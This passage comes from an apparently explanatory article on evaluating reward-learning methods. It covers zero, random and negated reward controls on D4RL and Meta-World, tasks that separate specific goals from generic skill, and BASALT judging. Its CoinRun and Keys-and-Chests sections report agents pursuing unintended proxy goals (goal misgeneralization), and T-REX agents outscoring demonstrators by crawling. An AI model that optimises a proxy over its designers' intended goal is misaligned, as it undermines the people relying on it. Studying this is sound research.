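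The Hopper and the Ant resemble EarlyTerm+, because an agent that moves forward can earn more by lasting longer. None of the standard running tasks resembles EarlyTerm−. A useful counterpart would place a finish line ahead of the Hopper, end the episode when the robot crosses it, and subtract a point for every step taken. An agent that had learned to hop for as long as possible would have a reason to stop just short of the line.

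Another diagnostic task, InitShift, shows that an algorithm can imitate the expert successfully and still learn the goal poorly. The agent chooses left or right twice and ends in one of four places. The expert always goes right and reaches the best one, worth 2 points. The learner starts after a left turn, where another left leads to +1 and a right leads to −1. The demonstrations contain no information about what follows a left turn. Algorithms that learned rewards for combinations of states and actions tended to favour going right, and did worse than random. Christiano and colleagues' method succeeded because it could compare outcomes that the learner reached.

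A learner that always went right would have scored perfectly from the expert's starting position. A robot that imitates a demonstrator's stride without learning that the purpose is to move forward could also score perfectly. However, these tasks are tiny, and Freire and colleagues used mostly default settings for the algorithms. The experiments show that the failures can happen, but not how often they affect results on a running robot.

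### Which parts of running forward are generic

Balance is a generic skill on the Hopper. An agent can learn it from a constant positive reward if falling ends the episode, and almost any goal that involves moving requires it. Movement is also largely generic, since DIAYN and METRA produce it without reference to the task.

The direction of travel is specific to the task. If a reward treats forward and backward alike, a robot trained with it will run forward only by luck, because of some feature of its body, or because someone selects a training run in which it does. The experiment suggested earlier for T-REX, in which one learner hops forward and another backward, would test whether a method has learned direction.

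METRA's reward favours covering as much ground as possible in a fixed time, so fast movement can emerge as a generic skill without a task reward. A particular speed is more specific to the task. For example, a demonstrator might want the robot to walk at exactly 1 metre per second. The standard benchmarks always give more points for going faster, so they would penalise a method that correctly inferred this target.

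A person may care a lot about gait, but the true reward hardly measures it. Apart from differences in control cost, a HalfCheetah that crawls earns as many points per metre as one that runs. The crawling agent that T-REX produced from its first set of HalfCheetah recordings could therefore far outscore its demonstrator without learning to run. Someone who wanted the robot to run would have to watch it to notice the failure.

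## Experiments that replace the rewards in recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent only on a fixed record of earlier behaviour. Each entry lists a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. To use such a record for reward learning, researchers collect comparisons between recorded clips, fit a reward function to the comparisons, replace the original rewards with its outputs and run an offline algorithm on the modified record.

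Recorded data makes a wrong-reward control easy to run. When an agent learns by trial and error, changing the reward also changes what the agent tries, and therefore the data it learns from. With recorded data, the experimenter can replace the rewards with zeros without changing any state or action. Any difference in the final score then comes from the rewards, apart from random variation between runs.

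### Zeros and averages

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), Shin, Dragan and Brown ran this control on D4RL, a popular collection of recorded data. D4RL has several datasets for each robot. The "random" ones come from an untrained policy, "medium" from a partly trained one and "expert" from a good one. "Medium-replay" contains the behaviour of many policies, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data.

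For each dataset, Shin and colleagues trained agents on the true rewards, on zero rewards, and on the dataset's average reward at every step. The scores below are averages over three runs of advantage-weighted regression (AWR). The fifth column shows the score of a policy that acts at random.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
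| Hopper medium-replay | 1,045.6 | 1,127.4 | 954.6 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
| HalfCheetah medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| Maze2D medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |

On the Hopper data, training with the constant reward worked slightly better than training with the true one, and on the HalfCheetah data both trivial rewards gave results within 5% of the true reward's. In Maze2D, where the agent pushes a ball through a maze to a fixed target, both gave worse results than acting at random. The Maze2D recordings show trips to randomly chosen places, so an agent that only imitates them does not learn to head for the target.

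The last column measures how much an agent loses without the true reward. Let T be the score with the true reward, and let B and W be the best and worst of the other three scores. Then

degradation = max(T − B, 0) / (T − W) × 100%

For Maze2D medium, T is 134.6, B is 44.8 (the random policy) and W is 30.5 (the average reward), so (T − B)/(T − W) = 89.8/104.1, or 86.3%.

Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20% and chose five datasets for their main tests: two mazes, a traffic simulation, HalfCheetah random and Kitchen complete, in which a robot arm operates kitchen objects. The mazes easily meet the threshold, but two of the other three choices are doubtful.

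HalfCheetah random is right at the threshold, at 20.0%. With the true reward, AWR scored only 11.0 on this dataset, compared with over 4,000 on the medium data, so it had barely learned the task. The dataset passes mainly because replacing the rewards with zeros led to a score of about −48. The best learned reward reached 113.7% of the true reward's performance, but this amounts to only about 41 points, or two metres of running.

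The Kitchen percentages don't follow from the scores shown with them. Kitchen complete and Kitchen partial have the same rounded scores (0.3 with the true reward, 0.2 with the average and 0.3 with zeros), but their listed degradations are 25.0% and 0.0%. Rounding could explain this difference, since scores of 0.34 and 0.255 both round to 0.3 and differ by 25%. But on Kitchen mixed, the average reward scored 0.5 and the true reward scored 0.3, so the formula gives zero regardless of rounding, while the listed value is 16.7%.

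### What a learned reward adds

Shin and colleagues also trained agents on rewards learned from comparisons between clips, using the true return to decide which clip was better. They scaled the results so that the random policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 100. Putting the trivial rewards from the previous table on the same scale shows how much the comparisons contributed. The learned-reward column gives results for their preferred way of choosing which clips to compare.

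| Dataset | Learned reward | Average reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 98.4 | 108.0 | 91.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 103.0 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Maze2D medium | 86.4 | −15.9 | −11.5 |

Maze2D is the only one of the three results that gives good evidence of reward learning, and it took just 15 comparisons. Without the last two columns, it looks like the method's weakest result. On the Hopper data, the constant reward beat the rewards learned with all five methods the researchers tried for choosing comparisons.

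### The algorithm matters as well as the data

AWR copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those that turned out well. The weight of an action is

exp((R − V) / β)

where R is the return that followed the action in the record, V is the estimated average return from that state, and β controls how strongly the difference counts. If every reward is zero, R and V are both zero and every action has a weight of 1. As Shin and colleagues point out, AWR is then identical to behavioural cloning, so its score depends on the quality of the recorded behaviour.

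Other algorithms give different results on the same data. CQL (conservative Q-learning) lowers its value estimates for actions that are missing from the data. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, it scored 5,602.9 with the true reward, 1,145.4 with the average reward and −512.2 with zero reward. The formula above gives a degradation of 73%, compared with 4.6% for AWR. A researcher could therefore reasonably use this dataset to test reward learning with CQL, but would reject it for AWR.

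A good dataset can also look useless if the algorithm performs poorly even with the true reward. On Maze2D medium, an algorithm called BEAR scored only 18.6 with the true reward, less than the random policy. The degradation is zero, but this is little evidence about whether the task requires a specific reward, because BEAR couldn't make use of the correct one.

For CQL, BEAR and a fourth algorithm, BCQ, the published percentages use a different denominator, the absolute value of T, which can greatly exaggerate small differences. On HalfCheetah random, BEAR scored 0.8 with the true reward and −0.5 with all rewards set to zero, which is listed as a 160.5% degradation. A degradation percentage is therefore informative only if the agent trained on the true reward performs reasonably well.

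### Random and reversed rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues ran a much larger set of controls, training about 16,000 agents. They replaced the true reward with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with its negative, so that good behaviour received the lowest reward. They tested five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks.

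The table shows their results for ATAC, an algorithm that estimates values pessimistically. Scores are averages over ten training runs, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The second column gives the average score of the recorded behaviour.

| Dataset | Recorded | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
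| Hopper medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On Hopper medium, all three wrong rewards led to higher scores than the true reward and far higher scores than cloning. The agents also fell much less often than the recorded ones. Episodes lasted 457 steps on average in the recorded data and 998 for agents trained on the negated reward, which penalised hopping forward. Imitation can't explain an improvement this large.

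On HalfCheetah medium, training with the wrong rewards gave roughly the same scores as cloning. On the medium-expert data, which contain both mediocre and excellent running, the wrong rewards cut ATAC's score by about half, because an agent needs some information about the task to choose between them.

On Hopper medium-replay, Shin and colleagues found that a constant reward did as well as the true one, whereas ATAC reached expert level with the true reward and did much worse with every wrong reward. These results seem to conflict, probably because AWR, the algorithm Shin and colleagues used, made poor use of the true reward. With a better algorithm, this dataset, which they excluded, is a fair test of reward learning.

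The other algorithms benefited less from wrong rewards on Hopper medium. IQL (implicit Q-learning), which many preference-learning studies use, scored 57.4 with the true reward and 53.1 with zeros, and CQL scored 85.0 and 55.0. The decision transformer, which predicts recorded actions from a requested return, scored between 62 and 64 with each of the four rewards.

Li and colleagues tuned every algorithm except the decision transformer separately for each dataset and reward, choosing the settings with the best true score in preliminary runs. This makes the controls stronger, which is useful when judging a reward-learning method, but it also makes the results overstate how well an agent would do if nobody knew the true reward at any stage.

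### Why pessimism can produce good behaviour

An offline algorithm can't test its value estimates for actions that are missing from the recorded data. If it overestimates the value of one of them, the agent will keep choosing that action, and no new data will correct the error. Many algorithms are therefore pessimistic, either assigning low values to unfamiliar actions or keeping the agent's choices close to the recorded ones.

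When every reward is zero, everything in the recorded data looks equally good to the agent, and everything outside it looks worse. The agent's best plan is therefore to stay in familiar situations for as long as possible. Li and colleagues call this the survival instinct. "Survival" here means staying within the data, which may or may not mean staying alive.

One example is a grid world where agents receive +1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. The recorded agents are not very good at the task. A recording stops if the agent touches the lava and otherwise continues to the end of the episode. An agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely, so the longest recordings are those that lead to the key.

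Suppose, for illustration, that an episode has ten steps, every recorded reward is zero, and the algorithm assigns a reward of −1 to each step after the record ends. The estimated return is −6 for a route that ends in the lava at step 4 and 0 for a route that leads to the key. The agent goes to the key without any information about the key's value. In Li and colleagues' experiment, an algorithm of this type learned the same successful policy from the zero, random and negated rewards. Cloning failed because it copies common actions one at a time without checking whether they lead to situations that the record doesn't cover.

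Hopper medium is similar. A recording stops when the robot falls, so longer recordings contain better hopping, and the score is almost proportional to the length. All HalfCheetah recordings last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate quality. This fits the results, in which ATAC with wrong rewards greatly outperformed cloning on Hopper medium but not on HalfCheetah medium.

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. Informally, their theorem makes three assumptions:

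- The record covers every situation and action that the best policy would encounter.
- The algorithm is sufficiently pessimistic.
- The data have a positive bias: any policy that stays within the record and does nearly as well as possible on the wrong reward also does nearly as well as possible on the true one.

The learned policy then comes close to the best possible true return and rarely strays outside the recorded data. The remaining error shrinks as the algorithm becomes more pessimistic and the dataset grows.

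The theorem depends heavily on its third assumption, which nearly states that the wrong reward is good enough within the data. Its main contribution is to show that pessimism constrains the agent to stay within the data over the long term. Data from an optimal policy always have a positive bias, because the agent can stay within them only by following that policy. Only experiments can show whether other datasets have this bias.

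Before training agents on wrong rewards for the Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged robot with a similar task, the researchers deleted the transitions in which the robot falls. Otherwise, an agent could have fallen and still stayed within the data. The deletion makes sense given the theory, but it complicates the comparison with the true reward. Someone had to decide to remove the falls, and that decision gives the agent some information about the task.

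Deleting the falls probably also explains some of CQL's failures. On Walker2d medium, CQL scored 81.4 with the original data and 2.0 with zero rewards, but it also scored only 2.1 with the true reward and the falls deleted. Its low score with zero rewards is therefore not strong evidence that it needs the true reward. On Hopper medium-replay, ATAC still scored 99.4 with the true reward after the deletion, so its drop to 65.7 with zero rewards was due to the reward.

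### Robot-arm tasks

The 15 robot-arm tasks come from Meta-World, a collection of tasks such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg. For each task, the researchers recorded ten runs of a hand-written controller and 100 runs of the same controller with random noise added. They tested the trained agents on new goals.

In the peg task, cloning succeeded 58% of the time. ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with zeros and 92% with the negated reward, but IQL's success rate fell from 60% with the true reward to 11% with the negated one. In the hand-insert task, ATAC's success rate fell from 80% with the true reward to 36% with zeros.

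The Meta-World tasks have no danger comparable to falling, but the recordings still favoured success. Li and colleagues modified the environment so that an episode ended when the arm reached its goal, and the algorithms treated that final state as one where the agent could stay indefinitely. Failed attempts timed out after 500 steps. They note that the original environment, which lacks this ending, generally doesn't have the same bias. A benchmark's name therefore isn't enough to tell whether its data favour good behaviour.

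### Measuring the bias

Li and colleagues suggest training on wrong rewards as a routine part of evaluating offline algorithms, and they propose a number to summarise the results. Let J* be an estimate of the best possible return, and let J_min be the lowest true return among agents trained on the zero, random and negated rewards. Then

estimated positive bias = J* / max(J* − J_min, 0)

With the expert's score of 100 as J*, ATAC's lowest score of 91.5 on Hopper medium gives a bias of 100/(100 − 91.5), or about 12. Its lowest score of 41.4 on HalfCheetah medium gives a bias of about 1.7. The bias is infinite if even the worst of the three agents matches the expert.

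Despite its name, the number depends on both the data and the algorithm. CQL's lowest score on Hopper medium was 36.9, which gives a bias of only 1.6 for the same recordings.

A low estimated bias doesn't make a dataset a good test of reward learning either. On Hopper random, ATAC scored 18.4 with random rewards, the lowest of its three wrong-reward scores, so the estimated bias is about 1.2. But it scored only 5.6 with the true reward, so a method that inferred the true reward perfectly would look like a failure. Shin and colleagues' formula detects this problem because it compares the trivial rewards with the true one.

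### Competence from the record and competence from survival

The offline experiments have a different confound from the live-long experiments on Atari games, and it needs a different remedy. The Atari agents learned to play through their own practice, whereas in the offline experiments the recordings already contain much of the competence, and the algorithm preserves or improves it.

The difference is clearest in HalfCheetah, where a constant reward gives an agent that learns by trial and error no reason to run. When AWR trained on the medium recordings with a constant reward, it scored 3,984.4, because the recorded robots were already running. Making all episodes the same length wouldn't help, since HalfCheetah's already are. More varied recordings would help, because the agent would have to choose between different kinds of behaviour.

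The Hopper has both confounds. The recordings contain competent hopping, and Shin and colleagues point out that with a positive constant reward, AWR gives more weight to recordings in which the robot stays up longer. With a zero reward, this effect disappears and AWR only copies the recorded behavior.

Their scores fit this explanation. The average reward beat the zero reward on all five Hopper datasets, for example by 1,192.8 to 963.6 on the medium data. On HalfCheetah, where the length of a recording contains no information, it scored higher on only three of five. With three runs per score, this evidence is only suggestive, but it is a good reason to run both controls, since a zero reward alone would not show everything an agent can learn from survival.

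### Studies that choose their data with this control

In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Choi, Jung and colleagues observe that most earlier papers on offline learning from preferences used D4RL, where wrong rewards can produce good policies. They therefore recorded new data in Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated robots.

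The LiRE method sorts clips into ranked lists instead of comparing unrelated pairs. It places each new clip by binary search, so a few comparisons determine the clip's order relative to every other clip in the list. The table gives success rates in percent on four Meta-World tasks. Both learned rewards used 500 comparisons, and all three agents used IQL.

| Task | True reward | Standard learned reward | LiRE |
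|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 88.3 | 9.6 | 67.2 |
| Box close | 93.4 | 10.3 | 51.5 |
| Button press with wall | 56.3 | 0.1 | 79.1 |
| Drawer open | 100.0 | 98.1 | 99.4 |

In the first three tasks, the choice of reward clearly matters. The standard method's low scores also suggest that the recordings alone are not enough to succeed, unless its learned rewards were misleading enough to do worse than all-zero rewards. Drawer open is less informative because both methods nearly match the true reward. Either the goal is easy to learn or almost any reward works, and only a run with trivial rewards could distinguish these explanations.

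Other researchers have adopted these datasets. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses them because they are "not learnable with incorrect rewards (random or constant)". *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) includes Choi and colleagues' button-press data but relies mainly on the DeepMind Control Suite, explicitly to avoid the survival instinct in D4RL. Its main recordings come from agents that explored without a task reward, so nobody selected them for good performance on the task. The recordings may still contain a lot of generic movement, which a zero-reward run would reveal.

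*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) follows Shin and colleagues more directly by reporting two reference scores for every offline task, one for an agent trained on the true reward and one for an agent trained on zeros. In most of its tasks, these are upper and lower bounds on the scores from learned rewards. Reporting both scores is more useful than only declaring a dataset suitable, because readers can see how much the learned reward could affect the score with the algorithm used.

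Some studies still use comparisons that omit this information. *LEASE* (2024) compares its method with other preference-learning methods on D4RL data. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) evaluates its method on simulated robots by the returns of the trained agents and by the correlation between learned and true rewards. The correlation helps because a constant reward can't correlate with anything.

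*Similarity as Reward Alignment* also tests robustness by flipping up to 40% of the preference labels. This kind of test is especially vulnerable to the problem, because if training with a zero reward does well on a dataset, scores will stay high with wrong labels whether or not the method is robust.

How much a missing control matters depends on the dataset. Both studies use IQL, and Li and colleagues' results for IQL vary widely. On Walker2d medium-expert, IQL scored 111.0 with the true reward and 106.2 with every reward set to zero, so a high score there is almost no evidence that a method learned the right reward. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, it scored 94.8 and 56.5, so a learned reward can make a much larger difference to the score.

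## Tasks on which the goal and the generic skill come apart

A separating task is one on which generic skill alone scores badly, so an agent needs the specific goal to do well. Such a task doesn't require a new simulator. The Hopper that can earn 1,000 points by standing still can also do backflips, which an agent that has learned only to stay upright or hop forward has no reason to try.

### New tasks for the same robots

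After their benchmark experiments, Christiano and colleagues used the same method and settings to teach three behaviours that the benchmarks don't score:

| Task | Human comparisons | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper does backflips | 900 | Consistently flips, lands upright and repeats |
| HalfCheetah moves forward on one leg | 800 | Learned the behaviour |
| Enduro car keeps level with other cars | About 1,300 | Stays almost exactly level for much of the episode, but changes in the background confuse it |

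The comparisons for each robot took less than an hour, and only the preferences had changed. For the standard Hopper task, contractors were told to judge first by movement to the right and to use height to break ties. For the standard Ant task, they were told to put standing upright ahead of moving, so their feedback ranked a generic skill above the task.

The researchers gave the feedback for the three new behaviours themselves. They had no true reward for grading the agents, so they described each goal in words, judged how well the agent met it and published videos. The videos show the Hopper doing backflips, but the paper gives no success rates or independent ratings.

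Learning to balance or move forward would not by itself produce a backflip, although the robot still needs balance to land. The one-legged cheetah is a weaker test because it also has to move forward, so a reward for speed would produce part of the behaviour. Only the gait is specific to the request. In Enduro, an agent that had learned to drive fast would overtake other cars, and one that parked would be passed, so neither would stay level with them. However, the instructions also allowed for having no other cars around, so an agent could meet them by finding an empty stretch of road.

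None of the three experiments included a control trained on a wrong reward. DIAYN, the skill-discovery method, produced some flips on HalfCheetah without any task reward, so a flip alone doesn't prove that an agent learned from feedback. But DIAYN's flips were among many other skills it produced, whereas Christiano and colleagues chose the backflip in advance.

Later studies have made the tasks harder. *Preference Transformer* (2023) used 300 human comparisons to train a Hopper to rotate twice in each jump. A standard reward network scores one moment at a time, so it can't distinguish the first rotation from the second. An agent trained with such a network failed to learn the double flip, while one trained with a network that also uses earlier moments succeeded.

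*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also taught the Hopper a double backflip, using 1,032 preferences collected in 34 minutes. It taught the two-legged Walker to do the splits with 616 preferences, and HalfCheetah to stand up and sit with 601. These preference counts aren't comparable with Christiano and colleagues' because people in this study compared groups of clips, and each judgement produced several preferences.

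A task that separates the goal from the generic skill doesn't always need human judges. Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to write a reward for such behaviours by hand, but they did design one for the backflip. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) used that reward to answer comparisons automatically. A formula may miss things that a viewer would care about, such as a clean landing, but it can still test whether a method recovers a hidden rule, as long as standing still and running score badly under that rule.

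### Opposite goals from the same recordings

In the standard CartPole task, survival and the goal are identical. Shin and colleagues separated them by making every episode last 200 steps, even if the pole swung below the track or the cart left the visible area. They used recordings of 1,000 episodes of random actions to train agents for three goals: balancing the pole, spinning it clockwise as fast as possible, and spinning it counter-clockwise as fast as possible. In each case the cart was supposed to stay near the middle.

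The table shows how many of the 200 steps matched each goal, on average:

| Goal | Random recordings | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | 23.07 | 111.35 |
| Clockwise | 71.39 | 128.20 |
| Counter-clockwise | 72.12 | 190.37 |

A step counted as balanced if the pole was within 24 degrees of upright, and as spinning if the pole was moving in the requested direction. In both cases the cart also had to be in view.

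The two spinning tasks act as controls for each other. The pole can't move both ways at once, so a single policy's two spinning scores can't add up to more than 200. The two trained agents' scores add up to 318.57. A trivial reward doesn't favor either direction, so agents trained on it could match that total only if separate training runs happened to spin the pole in the right directions.

The recordings also provide a rough baseline, because an algorithm that copies recorded actions, as AWR does when every reward is zero, would score about as well as the recordings. All three agents did much better.

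The clockwise agent's score of 128 is not far above the score of about 100 that an agent would get by only keeping the cart in view, since a pole that swings back and forth spends about half its time moving in each direction. The counter-clockwise agent's 190 is close to the maximum. The two tasks are mirror images, so the gap probably comes from differences in training rather than in difficulty.

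Shin and colleagues did something similar in an open maze, using recordings of trips between randomly chosen places. They trained agents to circle the maze in either direction, stay near the top, or trace the shape of a Z or a 2. No recording contained a complete counter-clockwise circuit, so the counter-clockwise agent had to combine pieces of different trips. The evidence is drawings of the agents' paths, which are easy to check by eye but don't give a success rate.

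One of the researchers supplied the comparisons for the counter-clockwise circuit. In a small follow-up study, six recruited participants taught the same behaviour, and all succeeded. They also taught an agent to reach a target in the medium-sized maze, which has a true reward. With the best method for choosing comparisons, the agent scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 when trained on the true reward. Agents trained on trivial rewards had scored only about a quarter as much in the same maze, so most of this performance depended on what the participants taught.

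In another version of this maze, the supervisor wanted the agent to avoid a region in the middle on its way to the target. After 25 comparisons, the agent took a longer route around the region. An agent that was only good at reaching targets quickly would have gone straight through, so this task separates efficient navigation from what the supervisor wanted.

### Moving the coin

A researcher can also keep the goal and change the environment after training. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right without touching obstacles. Only the coin gives a reward, but an agent that just keeps moving right and stays alive will also collect it.

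Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels of this kind with PPO and the true reward, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended.

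These agents received the correct reward throughout and did not have to infer it, so the experiment shows a second way a reward-learning test can go wrong. Even if a method learns the reward perfectly, the agent trained on it may learn a simpler goal that earned just as much during training. To find out whether a failure comes from the learned reward or the agent, researchers would need to train another agent on the true reward and give it the same test.

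An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by making the coin invisible. *CoinRun* (2023) makes a similar comparison, using a scripted player that randomly alternated between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. This player collected the coin in 55.50% of test levels, while the paper's standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, collected it in 59.13%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

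When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, their agents became much more likely to pursue it, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins elsewhere. These results fit the earlier theoretical example, in which one trajectory of a different kind ruled out survival as the goal.

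Other tasks need more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent controlling a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept going to that corner when they moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner. The agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

Another of their games, Keys and Chests, separates a goal from a resource that helps to achieve it. The agent earns a reward for opening chests and needs a key for each one. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was always useful. In the test levels, where keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Collecting the extra keys only delayed the reward.

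Changing the environment doesn't always produce a test with a right answer. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which shows that it relied on colour more than shape. Nothing in training had indicated which of the two mattered, so whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted.

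### Minecraft tasks without a scoring rule

BASALT, the Minecraft competition, uses tasks that are hard to express as a reward function. Shah and colleagues chose Minecraft because it allows many goals. Players can explore, farm and build, so being good at the game doesn't determine what an agent should do next. In Pong, by contrast, a player can do little except return the ball or miss it.

There are four tasks, with the time limits used in 2022:

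- Find a cave without digging down to it, and end the episode inside it (3 minutes).
- Build a waterfall, then take a scenic picture of it (5 minutes). The agent's view when it ends the episode counts as the picture.
- Build a pen next to a village house and enclose at least two animals of the same kind (5 minutes).
- Build a house in the style of the village without harming the village (12 minutes).

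Teams receive these descriptions and recordings of people doing the tasks. For the evaluation, judges watch videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same Minecraft world and choose the better one. A rating system called TrueSkill converts the choices into a score x for each agent on each task. The organisers then rescale it as

(x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across agents. Using at least 1 in the denominator stops tiny differences from looking large when all the agents behave alike.

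The cave task comes closest to rewarding a generic skill. An agent that explores widely will probably come across a cave, and then only has to recognise it and stop. General exploration is much less likely to produce a house in a particular style.

In the first MineRL BASALT competition, the top three teams had average scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, compared with −0.21 for the organisers' behavioural-cloning baseline. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that each of these teams did well on a different task, and that no team made much progress on the house-building task.

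For the 2022 competition, teams could start from VPT, a model that had already learned to play Minecraft from videos. The table shows selected results from Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*:

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two human experts | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
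| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Behavioural-cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

All the 2022 entries could navigate the world, and Milani and colleagues note that they differed mainly in how well they placed blocks and how coherently they acted. This is how a separating task should work, since a generic skill that every agent has no longer determines the ranking.

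### Hand-written solutions and human judges

A high BASALT score doesn't show that a method inferred the task from feedback, because the rules allowed teams to program parts of the solution by hand. GoUp trained image-recognition models to find caves, animals and flat ground, and wrote scripts for the steps it could describe precisely. Its house-building agent followed hard-coded routines for pillars, walls and doors. The 2021 winner, KAIROS, also combined learned navigation with programmed behaviour. Both teams wrote much of what the task description meant into the code themselves.

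The 2022 KAIROS entry kept closer to the competition's purpose by learning a reward from human comparisons and training an agent on that reward together with the demonstrations. It won a research prize but scored slightly below the cloning baseline. This could mean that the learned reward was poor, or that reinforcement learning in Minecraft was too difficult with the available computing power. The organisers retrained finalists' agents for at most four days on one graphics processor. Researchers could investigate this on the Hopper by training an agent on the true reward, but BASALT has no true reward.

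Human judgement is also slow. The 2022 BASALT evaluation used 3,049 comparisons from 65 people and took 273 hours of work, or more than five minutes per comparison. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' study needed three to five seconds to compare two short clips. The BASALT judges also had to explain their choices, which helped the organisers identify and remove 417 low-quality answers.

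Even so, the results are noisy. In 2021, judges called 80% of comparisons draws. The rate fell to between 28% and 44% in 2022, depending on the task, although Milani and colleagues caution that the switch from contractors to crowd workers may explain the change. The 2021 organisers thought another round of judging could plausibly have changed the order of the top three teams. Scores also depend on which agents took part, so the rise in the winning score from 0.67 in 2021 to 0.73 in 2022 doesn't show that agents improved.

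*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) turned the competition into a permanent benchmark to reduce these problems. It includes the 2022 judgements and videos of 17 players, including the two human experts, so that researchers can compare a new agent with a fixed group. No agent had matched the human players by then.

The judges also answered detailed questions about each pair of videos. GoUp's agent created waterfalls about as often as the human players, but it did worse on every other criterion, including choosing a good location and taking a good picture. Recording only whether a waterfall appeared would not have measured most of what the task asked for.

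Milani and colleagues added a fifth task, making a diamond shovel, which has an explicit reward so that researchers can test ideas quickly. They also encourage work on automated judges to supplement human ones. Automated judges would save a lot of time, but they might score general competence as success at the task, so they would need their own wrong-reward controls.

### Ranking by time on a separating task

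T-REX's experiment with time-based rankings used only robots that were learning to run forward. One of the 2021 BASALT teams, NotYourRL, tried a related idea on tasks with more specific goals. The team planned to learn a reward from human comparisons but ran out of time, so it labelled pairs of clips automatically with three rules:

- A clip of a human demonstration is better than a clip of the trained agent.
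- A clip of the trained agent is better than a clip of random actions.
- A clip from later in an episode is better than an earlier one.

The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks. But training on its reward did not visibly improve the agent's behaviour, so the team submitted an agent trained only by imitation. According to Shah and colleagues, the good and bad clips may have been easy to tell apart without conveying enough about the task. For example, a model could often identify a human player by smooth, purposeful movement, which looks much the same whether the player is searching for a cave or a place to build a house.

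This is weak evidence against time-based ranking, because the observation was informal and the training algorithm may have failed for other reasons. The team's time rule also compared moments within an episode, while T-REX compared checkpoints from different stages of training. Neither NotYourRL nor the other experiments above ranked a learner's checkpoints by training time on a separating task, so T-REX's claim about watching a learner improve remains untested on the tasks where it would matter most.

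The two-learner experiment suggested earlier for T-REX would take few resources to run in CartPole, with one learner spinning the pole clockwise and the other counter-clockwise.

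## Examining the learned reward instead of the score

Once a method has learned a reward function, a researcher can apply the function to any recording and see which behaviour it rewards most. This can expose a reward that produced a good score for the wrong reason. But if all the recordings come from agents that improve at everything together, a reward for a generic skill can still pass the check.

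### Plotting predicted return against true return

Brown and colleagues applied T-REX's learned rewards to recordings of varied quality, including some much better than the best demonstration. They plotted each recording's return under the learned reward against its true return. If the learned reward is accurate, the points lie along a rising line. (The researchers rescaled the predicted returns to the range of the true ones, so the plots show only whether the two rise together.)

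The correlation was good in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and T-REX beat its best demonstration in all five. The correlation was weaker in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero. T-REX still achieved one of its highest scores relative to its demonstrations in Q\*bert, so a weaker correlation doesn't rule out a high score.

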